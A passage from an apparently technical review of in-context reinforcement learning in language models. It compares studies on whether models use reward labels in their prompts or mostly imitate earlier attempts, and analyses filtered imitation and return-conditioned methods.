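The researchers took five past attempts at each of 100 writing problems and randomly gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 10. A second prompt contained the same attempts, all with a reward of 1. For each of the 2,048 attention heads in the last 32 layers, they measured the average attention to the text of each attempt, subtracted the corresponding value for the second prompt, and correlated the difference with the reward label. The correlation was statistically significant for 597 heads (29%), compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these heads,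 249 attended more to high-reward attempts and 348 to low-reward ones.

Because the labels were randomised, an attempt marked 10 was no better on average than one marked 1. The quality of the writing therefore cannot explain the correlations, and the model must be responding to the labels. But Song and colleagues go too far when they describe some heads as tracking successful examples, because those heads respond to the number 10 whatever text it accompanies.

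The effects may also be small. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of only about 0.09 is statistically significant, so a head can count among the 597 even if the label explains less than 1% of the variation in its attention. And the researchers did not compare the label with an irrelevant one, such as a page number of 1 or 10, which might well shift attention too.

A model that reads a reward has learned from it only if the reward changes its next response in a way that tends to raise the score. Song and colleagues measured attention but did not test whether the altered labels changed what the model wrote. The reward information may never reach the output, or a stronger tendency to copy may override it.

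Even if the heads do affect the output, more than one explanation would fit. A head that attends to high-reward attempts and helps the model copy them would be doing filtered imitation, with the filtering inside the model. Heads that attend to low-reward attempts might help the model avoid old mistakes, as Song and colleagues suggest, or repeat them. The natural follow-up would be to disable the 597 heads and examine the next response. Demircan and colleagues did something similar with Llama's temporal-difference feature, so their evidence about mechanism is stronger, although their task was much simpler.

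There is also a theoretical argument that attention can turn rewards into better choices. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, study models that improve their answers using rewards in the prompt, including rewards the models assign themselves. They prove that a network with a single layer of simplified attention can imitate a policy-optimisation algorithm, which shifts probability towards better-rewarded actions. The proof covers a simple class of multi-armed bandits (problems of repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown) and assumes sufficient pretraining with a special objective. It answers the objection that frozen attention layers could not do this. Commercial language models were trained differently, so experiments are needed to determine whether they do it.

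### Later tests

Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, provide a useful comparison from outside the dispute. They gave language models a history of situations, choices and rewards, and asked for the next choice. They also tried a hybrid method, in which the model only predicts the reward of each option, several times over. A program then picks the option with the highest score

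S(a) = μ̂ₐ + βσ̂ₐ,

where μ̂ₐ is the average prediction for option *a*, σ̂ₐ is the spread of the predictions, and β sets how strongly the program favours uncertain options. In simulated film-recommendation problems where rewards depended on the numbers in a highly non-linear way, the hybrid did better than letting the model choose for itself. A model can evidently extract useful information about reward from its prompt and still not choose as well as that information would allow.

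Conventional bandit algorithms that worked on numerical representations of the text also matched or beat the language-model methods overall, with a fraction of the computation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models remain uncompetitive with standard algorithms on bandit problems. In their own tasks, knowledge of arithmetic, prose or household science helps a language model make a decent first attempt, while a standard algorithm would have to start without any.

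The most direct challenge is still Kwon and colleagues' finding that false rewards hardly change the improvement. They tested six other models, none known to exceed 100 billion parameters, and the two groups share only one benchmark, ScienceWorld.

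## What happens when rewards are flipped, randomised or removed?

Song and colleagues treated a drop in performance without informative rewards as a sign that their models were optimising reward. Kwon and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which the prompt presented the model's good attempts as bad and its bad attempts as good. Their paper, which has also appeared as *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*, makes the most thorough case for the imitation account. However, some of its figures support that account less well than its conclusions suggest.

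### Whole runs with false rewards

The first experiment used Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights, on 40 tasks from each of the benchmarks HumanEval+, MBPP+ and ScienceWorld. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are collections of short Python problems in which the reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes. Each run lasted 50 episodes for the programming tasks or 10 for ScienceWorld, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

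They changed only what the surrounding program wrote beside each attempt. In the normal version it wrote the true reward *r*. In the flipped version it wrote

r_flipped = r_max + r_min − r,

so a program that passed 90% of its tests appeared with a score of 0.1. Another version drew each score at random from the range of rewards that the tasks actually produced, and another left the scores out. Random sampling served as the baseline.

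With flipped rewards, the curve stayed well above the baseline on all three benchmarks and closer to the curve with true rewards, though slightly below that curve on the two programming benchmarks. If the gain over the baseline came from learning which attempts earned more, flipping the rewards should have eliminated it. Random and missing rewards gave results that the team could not distinguish from those with true rewards. The curves show the score on the current attempt, not the best so far. The ScienceWorld result is especially hard to explain as reward learning, because the prompt included an instruction to imitate attempts with higher returns, and a model that followed it under flipped rewards would have copied its worst attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, showed a similar pattern in ScienceWorld.

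Kwon and colleagues averaged each task's final score over the three seeds and compared conditions task by task. The table gives the mean differences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | True minus random rewards | True minus no rewards |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (scores from 0 to 1) | +0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | +0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) |
| MBPP+ (scores from 0 to 1) | +0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | +0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) |
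| ScienceWorld (scores spanning about 80 points) | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | +2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |

All six intervals include zero, but they are wide. The researchers acknowledge that true rewards may still have small benefits, but argue that even the upper ends of the intervals are a small fraction of the total improvement over random sampling. They plot that improvement but don't give a number for it, so the argument is hard to check. An advantage of 0.098 would be substantial on MBPP+, where the same model passed only about a quarter of the tests in one of their later experiments. They also left the most informative comparison, true against flipped rewards, out of the statistical check.

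In the programming runs, rewards were probably less useful than they could have been because the prompt didn't always include the model's best earlier attempt. The prompt had room for ten attempts, and once there were more than ten, the surrounding program chose which to include at random. By the last episode it was choosing from 49, so the best attempt had only about a 20% chance of appearing. When it was left out, the model couldn't return to it. The ScienceWorld prompt included every earlier attempt, so it avoided this problem.

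Improvement on random rewards also doesn't rule out reinforcement learning. Language models can improve when researchers train their weights by ordinary reinforcement learning with random rewards, and nobody concludes that the training algorithm wasn't reinforcement learning. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 trained on the same responses and random rewards but improved by different amounts, so the gain evidently depended on what each model was like beforehand. By the same reasoning, Kwon and colleagues' runs are good evidence that the gain on their tasks didn't need the information in the rewards, but weaker evidence that the model couldn't use that information.

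### The same attempts with different labels

Histories diverge in full runs, so Kwon and colleagues ran a second experiment with a fixed history. For each programming task, they sampled five attempts without any history and put the same five into every prompt, changing only the rewards. They tested six models on 30 problems from each of the two programming benchmarks, giving 360 task-model pairs.

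They counted a pair as reward-sensitive if the model scored higher with true rewards than with random rewards, flipped rewards or no history. If true rewards beat the no-history baseline but failed to beat one or both kinds of false reward, they counted the improvement as reward-agnostic.

| Model | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 50 | 8 | 2 |
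| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

The most common result was no improvement. The two weakest models gained nothing on 50 of their 60 problems, so they showed little improvement to explain. Of the 147 pairs that did improve, the 14 that were sensitive to reward look negligible, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that reward has little direct influence.

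The classification can't really support that conclusion because of how it handles ties and chance. If rewards made no difference and no two scores were equal, true rewards would come first out of the three versions a third of the time, and about 49 of the 147 improvements would count as reward-sensitive by chance. The actual number is far lower. Either true rewards made the models worse, which nobody suggests, or ties were very common. If ties are the whole explanation, they must account for roughly 70% of the improvements.

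Ties occur easily in programming. If one of the five attempts in the prompt is a working program, a capable model may reach a perfect score whatever the labels are. The classification counts this as a reward-agnostic improvement, although the problem was too easy to reveal any effect of reward. A tie at 100% shows that the model can recognise or rebuild a good program without help from the label, but not that it would ignore the label on a harder problem. Each score is also an average over only 15 programs, so some of the 14 reward-sensitive cases are probably due to chance.

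Kwon and colleagues applied the same categories to the full runs and got a very different result. On MBPP+, half of the improvements were reward-sensitive. This is not strong evidence for reward learning, because chance alone could produce the same share. If all four conditions, including the baseline, were equally good and never tied, true rewards would beat the baseline in half of the tasks and beat all three alternatives in a quarter. Comparing the average score under each label, excluding the tasks that every version solves, would be more informative than either count.

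### How often the model repeats an attempt

The third experiment looked directly at copying. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B a fixed history of ten sampled programs and followed two of them, the one with the highest reward and the one with the lowest. They measured how much the presence of a program in the prompt raised the probability that the model would write it again:

ΔLOO(τ\*) = log π(τ\* | q, M) − log π(τ\* | q, M without τ\*).

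Here τ\* is the program of interest, *q* is the task, *M* is the set of ten attempts, and "LOO" stands for "leave one out". Both prompts also contain the usual instructions. The logarithms are averages per token. The value for the worst program was 0.416 when the prompt showed no rewards, which means that each token became about 1.5 times as probable on average. Over a program of 50 tokens, that would multiply the probability of the exact text by about a billion. Even this increase may not produce many copies, because the exact text, including its comments and variable names, is so improbable to start with.

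The team therefore also counted actual repetitions. They sampled 500 programs per condition and compared their syntax trees, which record the code's structure but not its layout, with those of the programs in the history. The last column of the table below gives the share of outputs that matched any of the ten attempts, in the runs that followed the best one.

| What the prompt contained | Repeats worst attempt (%) | Repeats best attempt (%) | Repeats any attempt (%) |
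|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.7 | 1.1 | 16.3 |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1 | 1.8 | 34.3 |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5 | 3.0 | 30.5 |
| Followed attempt's reward flipped | 3.0 | 1.6 | 30.5 |
| All rewards set to 0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 27.3 |
| Instruction to try a different direction | 2.4 | 2.3 | 30.0 |
| Followed attempt placed first | 2.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| Followed attempt placed last | 3.2 | 13.2 | 41.9 |
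| Five extra copies of followed attempt | 3.5 | 22.8 | 45.4 |
| Short written thought before the answer | 1.3 | 5.7 | 28.6 |
| Attempts plus a written reflection | 1.4 | 3.0 | 18.1 |

The first row shows how often matches occur by coincidence, because the model wrote the ten attempts itself and tends to write similar programs again. Showing the attempts raised the match rate from 16.3% to 34.3%, with no rewards in the prompt. Setting every reward to zero lowered it only to about 27%, and explicitly telling the model to try something different had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that the model copies the attempts it is shown.

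Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found a similar tendency in agents that handle a stream of different tasks, such as writing code to query hospital records. The more closely a new task resembled one in the agent's memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its mistakes. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, every episode repeats the same task, so the new task is identical to the stored ones.

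However, copying alone doesn't explain why scores rise. Without rewards, showing the model its earlier attempts raised repetition of the worst program from 0.7% to 3.1%, but of the best one only from 1.1% to 1.8%. A model that only copied in this way would have no obvious reason to improve. About two thirds of the model's outputs also matched nothing in the prompt. Any improvement in those outputs must come from something other than copying whole programs, such as reusing a good line or avoiding an error the model can spot in the code.

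The larger increase for the worst program could occur even if the model has no preference for bad code. The best program may resemble several of the other nine, in which case including it adds little. An unusual failure resembles none of the others, so the model is unlikely to write it unless it appears in the prompt.

Kwon and colleagues stress that position matters more than reward. Moving the best program to the end of the history raised its repetition from 3.0% to 13.2%, a far larger change than any they produced by altering a label. But moving the worst program there raised its repetition only from 2.5% to 3.2%. With five extra copies, repetition was 22.8% for the best program and 3.5% for the worst. A model that simply copied the most recent or most frequent program would have repeated the worst one much more often too.

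So the model was selective, but the experiment doesn't show why. The rewards in these prompts were true, so the label may have discouraged the model from copying the bad program, or the model may equally have judged the code for itself. Repeating the position test with flipped rewards would separate these explanations. It would also be a stronger test of reward learning than flipping a label in the middle of the list, where the model seems to rarely copy any single program.

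Written text also made the model more selective. When it wrote a short thought before its answer, it repeated the best program in 5.7% of cases and the worst in 1.3%. Adding a written reflection to the raw attempts cut overall repetition to 18.1%, close to the level with no history, without reducing repetition of the best program below 3.0%. Kwon and colleagues write that with the attempts restored, the results resemble those of the other variants. That is true of the leave-one-out measure, but repetition fell more than it did with zero rewards or with the instruction to try a different direction.

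### How large is the effect of reward?

The reward labels changed replay in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. True rewards made the best program more likely to recur and the worst less likely, and flipping either program's reward reversed the change. Kwon and colleagues grant this but argue that the effect was small. For the worst program, the leave-one-out value was 0.416 with no rewards, 0.360 with the true reward and 0.474 with a flipped one. The larger shift from the no-reward value, 0.058, is 14% of the effect of showing the program at all.

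The 14% figure is rather conservative because it is measured from a prompt without rewards, which is a sensible midpoint. The label's full influence is the difference between calling the same program the worst and calling it the best, which is 0.114, or 27% of the presence effect. The researchers' own method can also give more than 14%. In their appendix, flipping all ten rewards instead of one gives a value of 0.494, a shift of 19% from the prompt without rewards and 32% from the prompt with true ones. The reward is still the smaller influence, but by a factor of three or four rather than seven.

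Flipping the best program's reward had an even larger effect on how often the model actually repeated that program. The model repeated it in 3.0% of its outputs when the reward was true and in 1.6% when the reward was flipped. Without any history, it wrote the program 1.1% of the time, so the rate was 1.9 percentage points higher with the true reward and 0.5 points higher with the flipped one. On these figures, changing one number removed about three quarters of the effect of showing the best program. When all ten rewards were flipped, the rate was 1.1%, the same as with no history.

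None of these percentages is certain enough to rely on heavily. The appendix gives 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the same flipped condition, which would cut the loss from three quarters to about a third. It also gives 14.9% instead of 13.2% for the best program in last place, and in one passage attributes that result to the worst program. The paper reports no confidence intervals for replay, but one comparison gives an indirect indication of the noise. Setting the worst program's reward to zero produced the same leave-one-out value as true rewards to four decimal places, presumably because the worst programs had already earned zero and the prompts were the same. Repetition was still 2.2% in one condition and 2.5% in the other. Sampling alone can therefore produce a difference of 0.3 points, so the change from 2.5% to 3.0% when the worst program's label was flipped may mean little.

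A stranger figure comes from the condition in which the prompt held attempts at a different task. The model wrote the worst program for the current task 4.7% of the time, more often than when that program was in the prompt. Kwon and colleagues list this condition for completeness in their appendix and don't analyse it. (The paper has other loose ends. The abstract announces four benchmarks, and the experiments cover three.)

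The leave-one-out results support the same conclusion as the replay counts and are more reliable because they don't involve sampling outputs. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether the model can't interpret the rewards or interprets them but mostly doesn't act on them. The shifts are in a consistent direction, which would be unlikely if the model couldn't interpret the rewards.

### Scrambled and irrelevant attempts

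If rewards contribute little, something about the attempts must help. To find out what, Kwon and colleagues again fixed the history at ten attempts and varied where they came from and how intact they were. The table gives the mean reward and standard deviation over five samples.

| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples on the same task | 0.250 ± 0.021 | −32.5 ± 4.5 |
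| History from a full ICRL run | 0.245 ± 0.032 | −42.2 ± 2.9 |
| That history with middle steps shuffled | 0.243 ± 0.023 | −38.6 ± 6.1 |
| That history with segments from two attempts interleaved | 0.251 ± 0.025 | −39.7 ± 5.9 |
| That history with a random token inserted | 0.242 ± 0.021 | not tested |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 ± 0.017 | −43.0 ± 4.1 |
| Random valid actions or code tokens | 0.102 ± 0.012 | −68.2 ± 3.9 |

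The ScienceWorld averages are negative because the simulator can impose a penalty, such as −100, when the model does something that ruins the task. An average of −42 implies that these penalties were common, so the differences between conditions probably reflect how often the model avoided them more than how much of the task it completed.

On MBPP+, damaging the programs did not lower the model's score, which was about 0.25 with all three kinds of damage. The first kind shuffled every line except the first and last. The second interleaved two programs, taking one to three lines at a time from either, and most of the results would not run. The third used a random token, which was enough to cause a syntax error. Kwon and colleagues infer that the model relies on the surface form of an attempt and not on its meaning.

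The damage was less thorough than that inference requires. One example concerns the Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. The two original programs both build a triangle of numbers, starting each row with the last entry of the row before. The interleaved version can't run because it uses a variable before defining it, but it still contains the formula for the next entry and the instruction for starting each row. A programmer could repair it quickly. These tests stop the code from running but preserve much of its meaning. When the researchers removed the meaning altogether by filling the history with random tokens, the score fell to 0.102.

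The shuffled ScienceWorld attempts look more relevant to reinforcement learning, because a learner that tracks which step led to which result should do worse when the steps are out of order. The model did no worse with shuffled attempts. But it scored −42.2 with ten intact attempts at the right task and −43.0 with ten at a different task, so there may have been no benefit for shuffling to remove.

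The experiment also lacks a condition with no history, so we can't tell which kinds of history helped and which did harm. The gap on MBPP+ between relevant attempts (0.245) and irrelevant ones (0.122) may exist partly because the relevant attempts helped, but the irrelevant programs may also have distracted the model. Kwon and colleagues conclude that attempts must be genuine tries at the target task. That fits MBPP+ fairly well, but the evidence from ScienceWorld is mixed. Independent samples on the same task did about ten points better there than attempts at another task, while the accumulated history did not.

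Attempts at other tasks can help in ScienceWorld when a program chooses them well. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, stored agents' raw attempts and outcomes, then retrieved similar ones for new tasks. Adding this memory raised the success rate on new ScienceWorld tasks from 9.4% to 20.0% with Llama-4-Scout, from 27.2% to 43.8% with Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 44.2% to 51.7% with Gemma-4-31B. How useful an attempt is apparently depends on what it has in common with the current task, and an attempt at the same task is only the simplest case.

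The first two rows of the table pose the most serious problem for the reward-learning account. A history the model built over a full run with true rewards was no better than ten independent samples on MBPP+ and about ten points worse in ScienceWorld. A reinforcement learner's later attempts should be better than its first ones, so a history that includes them should be more useful. Random selection from the history may have hidden some of the benefit on the programming tasks, but that explanation doesn't apply to ScienceWorld.

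Kwon and colleagues compare these results with a finding about ordinary in-context learning from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). Replacing the correct labels in worked examples with random ones barely reduced performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The format of the examples, the set of possible labels and the kind of text in the inputs mattered more. The parallel is suggestive, but the labels in those experiments answer different questions from the one the model has to solve. In direct ICRL, the prompt contains candidate answers to the question the model is solving, so a model that can recognise a good answer has less need of a score.

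### Where rewards made a clearer difference

The model seems to respond more to verbal feedback than to numbers, at least in ScienceWorld. Kwon and colleagues divided the score range into four equal parts and labelled them "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". With true labels, the model did about as well as with numbers. With flipped labels it did worse, whereas flipping the numbers had made no visible difference. Monea and colleagues, whose classification gains disappeared when they inverted the rewards, also gave feedback in words, telling the model that an answer was wrong or praising it for a correct one. In the programming tasks, verbal labels didn't make replay any more selective (the replay rate was 2.1% for the best program and 2.9% for the worst), so wording alone is unlikely to explain why the results differ.

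The model also did better on both programming benchmarks when the surrounding program filled the prompt with the highest-scoring attempts so far than when it used the lowest-scoring ones. This is not evidence that the model learns from reward, because the reward affected performance through the program's selection of attempts, not through the model's reading of the reward. But good and bad programs have much the same surface form, so the result does count against the strong claim that the content of an attempt is irrelevant.

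Some tests on tasks other than Kwon and colleagues' have found much greater sensitivity to feedback. In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large reasoning model, choose the training settings for a neural network that predicts how waves and fluids move. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 20 trials and saw the error from each earlier choice. The researchers then returned to recorded decisions, shuffled the errors among the settings already tried, and asked it to make the next choice again.

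As a control, Chan and Mora Jimenez rewrote the same errors in scientific notation, which changed more characters in the prompt but none of the information. In all 18 runs, shuffling moved the next choice further from the original than rewriting did. The typical difference was about as large as switching one of the twelve settings, such as the type of loss function, to another option. The model must therefore have used the match between choices and results. They caution that this doesn't make the response rational, and they didn't test whether it improved the final outcome.

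*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) asked language models to choose which genes to test next in a search for those with a particular biological effect. One version of the prompt listed the genes already tested and marked the successful ones, and the other gave the same list without the marks. Every model tested performed worse without the marks. Earlier work on similar tasks had disagreed. One group found that agents were largely insensitive to feedback, while another found that sufficiently capable models benefited greatly from it.

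## Is keeping only the successful attempts enough?

A program can use rewards even if the model ignores them, by leaving failed attempts out of the prompt. Kwon and colleagues' model did better with its highest-scoring attempts in the prompt than with its lowest-scoring ones. With this filtering, the model only has to imitate the examples, but its scores can still rise over successive attempts.

### Why copying successes raises the score

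Suppose that a model chooses action *a* with probability π(a), and that the action succeeds with probability s(a). Among the successes, *a* appears in proportion to how often the model tried it multiplied by how often it worked. A model that imitates those successes exactly will therefore choose it with probability

π_new(a) = π(a) s(a) / Σ_b π(b) s(b),

where the denominator is the old overall success rate. Here is one round with three actions:

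| Action | Old probability | Success rate | Successes per 100 attempts | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.23 |

Expected success rises from 0.35 to about 0.47. If the model makes new attempts with the new probabilities and the program filters again, expected success reaches 0.57, and after five rounds it reaches 0.73.

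The improvement doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If s̄ is the old success rate, the new one is

s̄_new = s̄ + Var(s) / s̄,

where Var(s) is the variance of the success rates, weighted by how often the model tries each action. In the example this is 0.35 + 0.0405/0.35. A variance can't be negative, so exact imitation of successes never lowers expected success. It stops helping only when all the actions that the model still tries work equally well.

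Keeping only the successful attempts has much in common with reinforcement learning. The system learns what works by trial and error, and reward determines which actions become more probable. With rewards of 0 and 1, the simplest policy-gradient method also ignores failures, because it multiplies their updates by zero. But practical versions usually subtract the average reward first, so a failure counts as negative and makes the action less probable.

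Filtered imitation has no such push. In the example, C is the best action, but after one round the model still chooses it least. In the full record, C worked 8 times out of 10 and A only 12 times out of 60. The filtered record contains only the 12 successes for A and the 8 for C, so A looks better. Without the failures, it is hard to tell whether an action has many successes because it is good or because the model tried it often. An action that the model never tries also stays at zero, however good it is, so filtering depends on some other source of exploration.

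### Learning labels from guesses

Monea and colleagues tested filtered imitation on five classification tasks with between 6 and 150 labels, in a paper first titled *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (2024). In Banking77 and CLINC150 the model identified what a user wanted, in NLU it sorted commands to a household robot, and in TREC it sorted questions by type. The prompt didn't list the labels, but the program restricted the model's answers to valid ones. The model labeled 5,000 or 10,000 queries one at a time and was told after each guess whether it was right.

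The researchers compared three ways of building the prompt:

- Naive includes every past guess with its feedback, in order, and drops the oldest when the prompt is full.
- Naive+ includes only the correct guesses. It also samples at a temperature of 2.0 instead of 1.0, which makes unlikely labels more probable.
- Stochastic also uses only correct guesses, but builds a new prompt for every query by including each one with a probability of 10%.

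The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on held-out queries before and after learning. The last column shows its accuracy when the examples have the correct labels from the dataset.

| Task (labels) | Naive | Naive+ | Stochastic | Correct labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (77) | 17.2 → 10.4 | 15.2 → 64.8 | 17.2 → 66.0 | 84.6 |
| CLINC150 (150) | 24.6 → 29.2 | 9.2 → 83.6 | 24.6 → 81.4 | 94.4 |
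| NLU (68) | 33.8 → 32.2 | 28.6 → 57.8 | 33.8 → 70.6 | 84.4 |
| TREC (6) | 47.6 → 41.2 | 32.6 → 74.4 | 47.6 → 83.6 | 87.2 |
| TREC-fine (50) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 7.0 → 61.0 | 23.8 → 74.0 | 76.0 |

With every attempt in the prompt, Llama ended up worse than it started on three of the five tasks. On Banking77, it ended up giving the same few labels to almost every input. When the failures were removed, Llama improved by a large margin on all five tasks. The temperature was also raised, but that isn't the main reason for the improvement. When the researchers ran Banking77 at the higher temperature with every attempt in the prompt, accuracy reached only 18.4%.

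Monea and colleagues say Naive fails because the models don't explore enough by themselves and have trouble using negative feedback. They add that a failure contains little information in these tasks. With 77 equally likely labels, a wrong guess rules out only one, while a correct guess rules out the other 76. This limits how far the result generalises. When there are only two options, a failure is exactly as informative as a success, and in a long task it may show which step to avoid.

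Larger models learned more from their successes. In the Qwen2.5 family, final accuracy on Banking77 with Stochastic rose from 36.4% for the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) to 79.4% for the largest (72 billion).

A variant called Approximate, which uses less computation than Stochastic, shows how learning only from successes can fail. Stochastic makes the model read a new prompt for every query, so Llama processed about 102 million tokens on Banking77. Approximate keeps a small number of prompts, usually eight, and adds each new success to some of them at random, which cut the total to about 540,000 tokens. Llama did almost as well as before. But with Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, one of the eight prompts became biased towards a single label, the model began to answer with that label every time, and the bias spread to the other prompts. With 32 or more prompts, Phi could learn.

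Every example in those prompts was correct. A model that gives every query the same label is still right whenever that label applies, and the filter keeps only those answers. The prompt therefore omits the many mistakes that would reveal the problem. The formula's guarantee assumes that the model exactly imitates one fixed choice, so it can't be relied on for a stream of different queries, where the model has to work out when each label applies.

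### Rewards removed, inverted or noisy

The researchers varied which guesses and what feedback on them the prompt included, to find out how much the feedback contributed. The table shows Llama's final accuracy in per cent. All runs labelled Naive in the table used the higher temperature.

| What the prompt contained | Banking77, Naive | Banking77, Stochastic | CLINC150, Naive | CLINC150, Stochastic |
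|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before learning | 15–16 | 17.2 | 9.2 | 24.6 |
| Correct guesses only | 64.8 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| All guesses, true feedback | 18.4 | 45.8 | 17.0 | 58.2 |
| All guesses, 10% of feedback wrong | 17.4 | 39.4 | 14.6 | 58.6 |
| All guesses, no feedback | 3.4 | 30.8 | 5.6 | 38.8 |
| All guesses, inverted feedback | 9.8 | 28.2 | 9.8 | 44.8 |
| Wrong guesses only | 6.0 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 20.8 |

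Monea and colleagues describe the gains without rewards or with inverted rewards as negligible. That is fair for Naive, which gained almost nothing or got worse, but not for Stochastic, which still rose from 17.2% to 30.8% on Banking77 with no feedback and to 28.2% with right answers labeled wrong and wrong answers labeled right. On CLINC150, inverted feedback was better than none. Depending on the task and the type of false feedback, these gains are roughly 40% to 60% of what Stochastic achieved with all guesses and true feedback.

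Some of the improvement therefore didn't depend on correct rewards. The researchers relate this to findings such as Min and colleagues' on wrongly labelled examples. The connection is plausible here because the prompt doesn't list the labels, and a past guess at least shows what a label looks like.

Even without a filter, when prompts could include any past guess, true feedback added 15 points on Banking77 and 19 on CLINC150 compared with no feedback. The size of that effect is uncertain because each run built up its own history. Filtering helped these models more: removing the failures, even though they were accurately labeled, added another 20 points on Banking77 and 23 on CLINC150.

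### Labels without meaning

Label names such as "declined transfer" help the model, so the researchers repeated the experiment with abstract labels that reveal nothing about the category. On Banking77, Llama's accuracy began at about 2%, close to the 1.3% expected from chance. It stayed there with Naive, but reached 45.4% with Naive+ and 35.0% with Stochastic. The model must have learned which labels match which queries from its own successful guesses.

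The model had to find successful attempts almost by chance. A model that guesses at random among 77 labels will be right about 130 times in 10,000 queries, and with 150 labels only about 67 times. This probably explains why the number of labels mattered so much. Stochastic brought Llama to 83.8% accuracy on TREC, which has 6 labels, but only to 16.2% on CLINC150, which has 150.

In another version, the prompt also included exemplars of the labels. Llama's final accuracy with Stochastic then rose from 16.2% to 65.0% on CLINC150 and from 35.0% to 58.4% on Banking77. Gemini, a Google model, benefited even more, going from 21.4% to 79.2% on Banking77. The models could evidently make good use of correct examples once they had them, and a shortage of early successes was holding them back. (The exemplars didn't always help. On TREC-fine, Llama fell from 25.8% to 3.6%.)

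### Who does the learning?

Monea and colleagues argue that the name "reinforcement learning" is justified because the system has to explore to find the correct answers. The abstract-label results support this argument. Monea and colleagues also remark that once the successes are in the prompt, conventional in-context learning can produce the improvement.

Both statements are correct, but they describe different parts of the system. Every example that passes the filter comes with the same praise, so the feedback gives the model no reason to prefer one example to another. A fresh copy of the model given the same prompt would do equally well, regardless of who found the examples. Within a filtered prompt, the model is therefore doing few-shot learning, with no variation in reward to learn from.

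Finding the successful examples depends on reward, but the program around the model does much of this work. It raises the temperature or shuffles the prompt to produce varied guesses, and it decides which of them to keep. The model makes sensible guesses and generalises from past successes to new queries. The whole system, program included, learns from reward by trial and error. This is "reinforcement learning" in a reasonable sense, but it is little evidence about whether the language model itself is a reinforcement learner.

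### Asking for a high return

A model could also do the filtering itself if it were given good and bad attempts with their scores and then imitated only the high-scoring kind. The system in *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) works this way. It is a transformer trained to predict actions from past states, past actions and a target return. Given a high target, it produces the kind of actions that tend to precede high returns. On Atari games and other standard tasks, it matched or exceeded leading methods for learning from recorded data, without estimating the value of any action.

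The mathematics is almost the same as for filtering. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the resulting policy is

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) P(R | s, a) / P(R | s),

where β is the policy that produced the data and R is the desired return. If R means "success", this is the earlier formula, applied separately in each state *s*.

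A filter discards poor attempts, while a return-conditioned model also trains on them and can use them to learn how the task works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect this to give the return-conditioned model an advantage when low-return attempts still contain useful information. Llama's results on Banking77 suggest that this information may not justify keeping those attempts, at least for a model that hasn't been trained to use it.

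They also prove when return-conditioning comes close to the return it asks for. If the outcome of any step differs from its usual one with probability at most ε, the desired return occurs in at least a fraction α of the data, and an episode lasts H steps, then the expected shortfall is at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

In a deterministic task ε is zero, so the shortfall disappears. The bound weakens quickly as ε rises. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 and 10 steps worth up to one point each, the bound on the shortfall is 12 points. Only 10 points are available, so it guarantees nothing.

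One of their examples shows how a bad action can appear among the successes as often as a good one, simply because it was tried more. Suppose the original policy chooses a good action 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, and that these succeed 90% and 10% of the time respectively. Each then produces 9 successes per 100 attempts overall. A model that conditions on success will choose between them evenly and succeed half the time, though the good action alone would succeed 90% of the time. Further rounds of fresh attempts would correct this, but a model learning from a fixed record doesn't get them.

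Even in deterministic tasks, return-conditioning has trouble when high returns are rare, and the data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a point moving at random around a goal, with a reward of 1 inside the goal and −1 in a ring around it. Almost every walk that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than inside the goal, so there were few walks with good returns to imitate, and the return-conditioned methods never achieved a positive score. They did well when the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal.

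These methods also generally cannot combine the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another. Q-learning and related methods can, because they estimate the value of each step rather than scoring only the whole attempt. In ICRL, filtering on final scores will discard a failed program that contains one excellent function, even if that function is needed for the next attempt.

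A related problem affects methods that label every attempt with the outcome it reached and then imitate it as an example of how to reach that outcome. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that existing methods of this type don't necessarily improve the policy, though a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. The guarantee for plain filtering requires attempts by the current policy at the same task, which direct ICRL provides.

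### When success is luck

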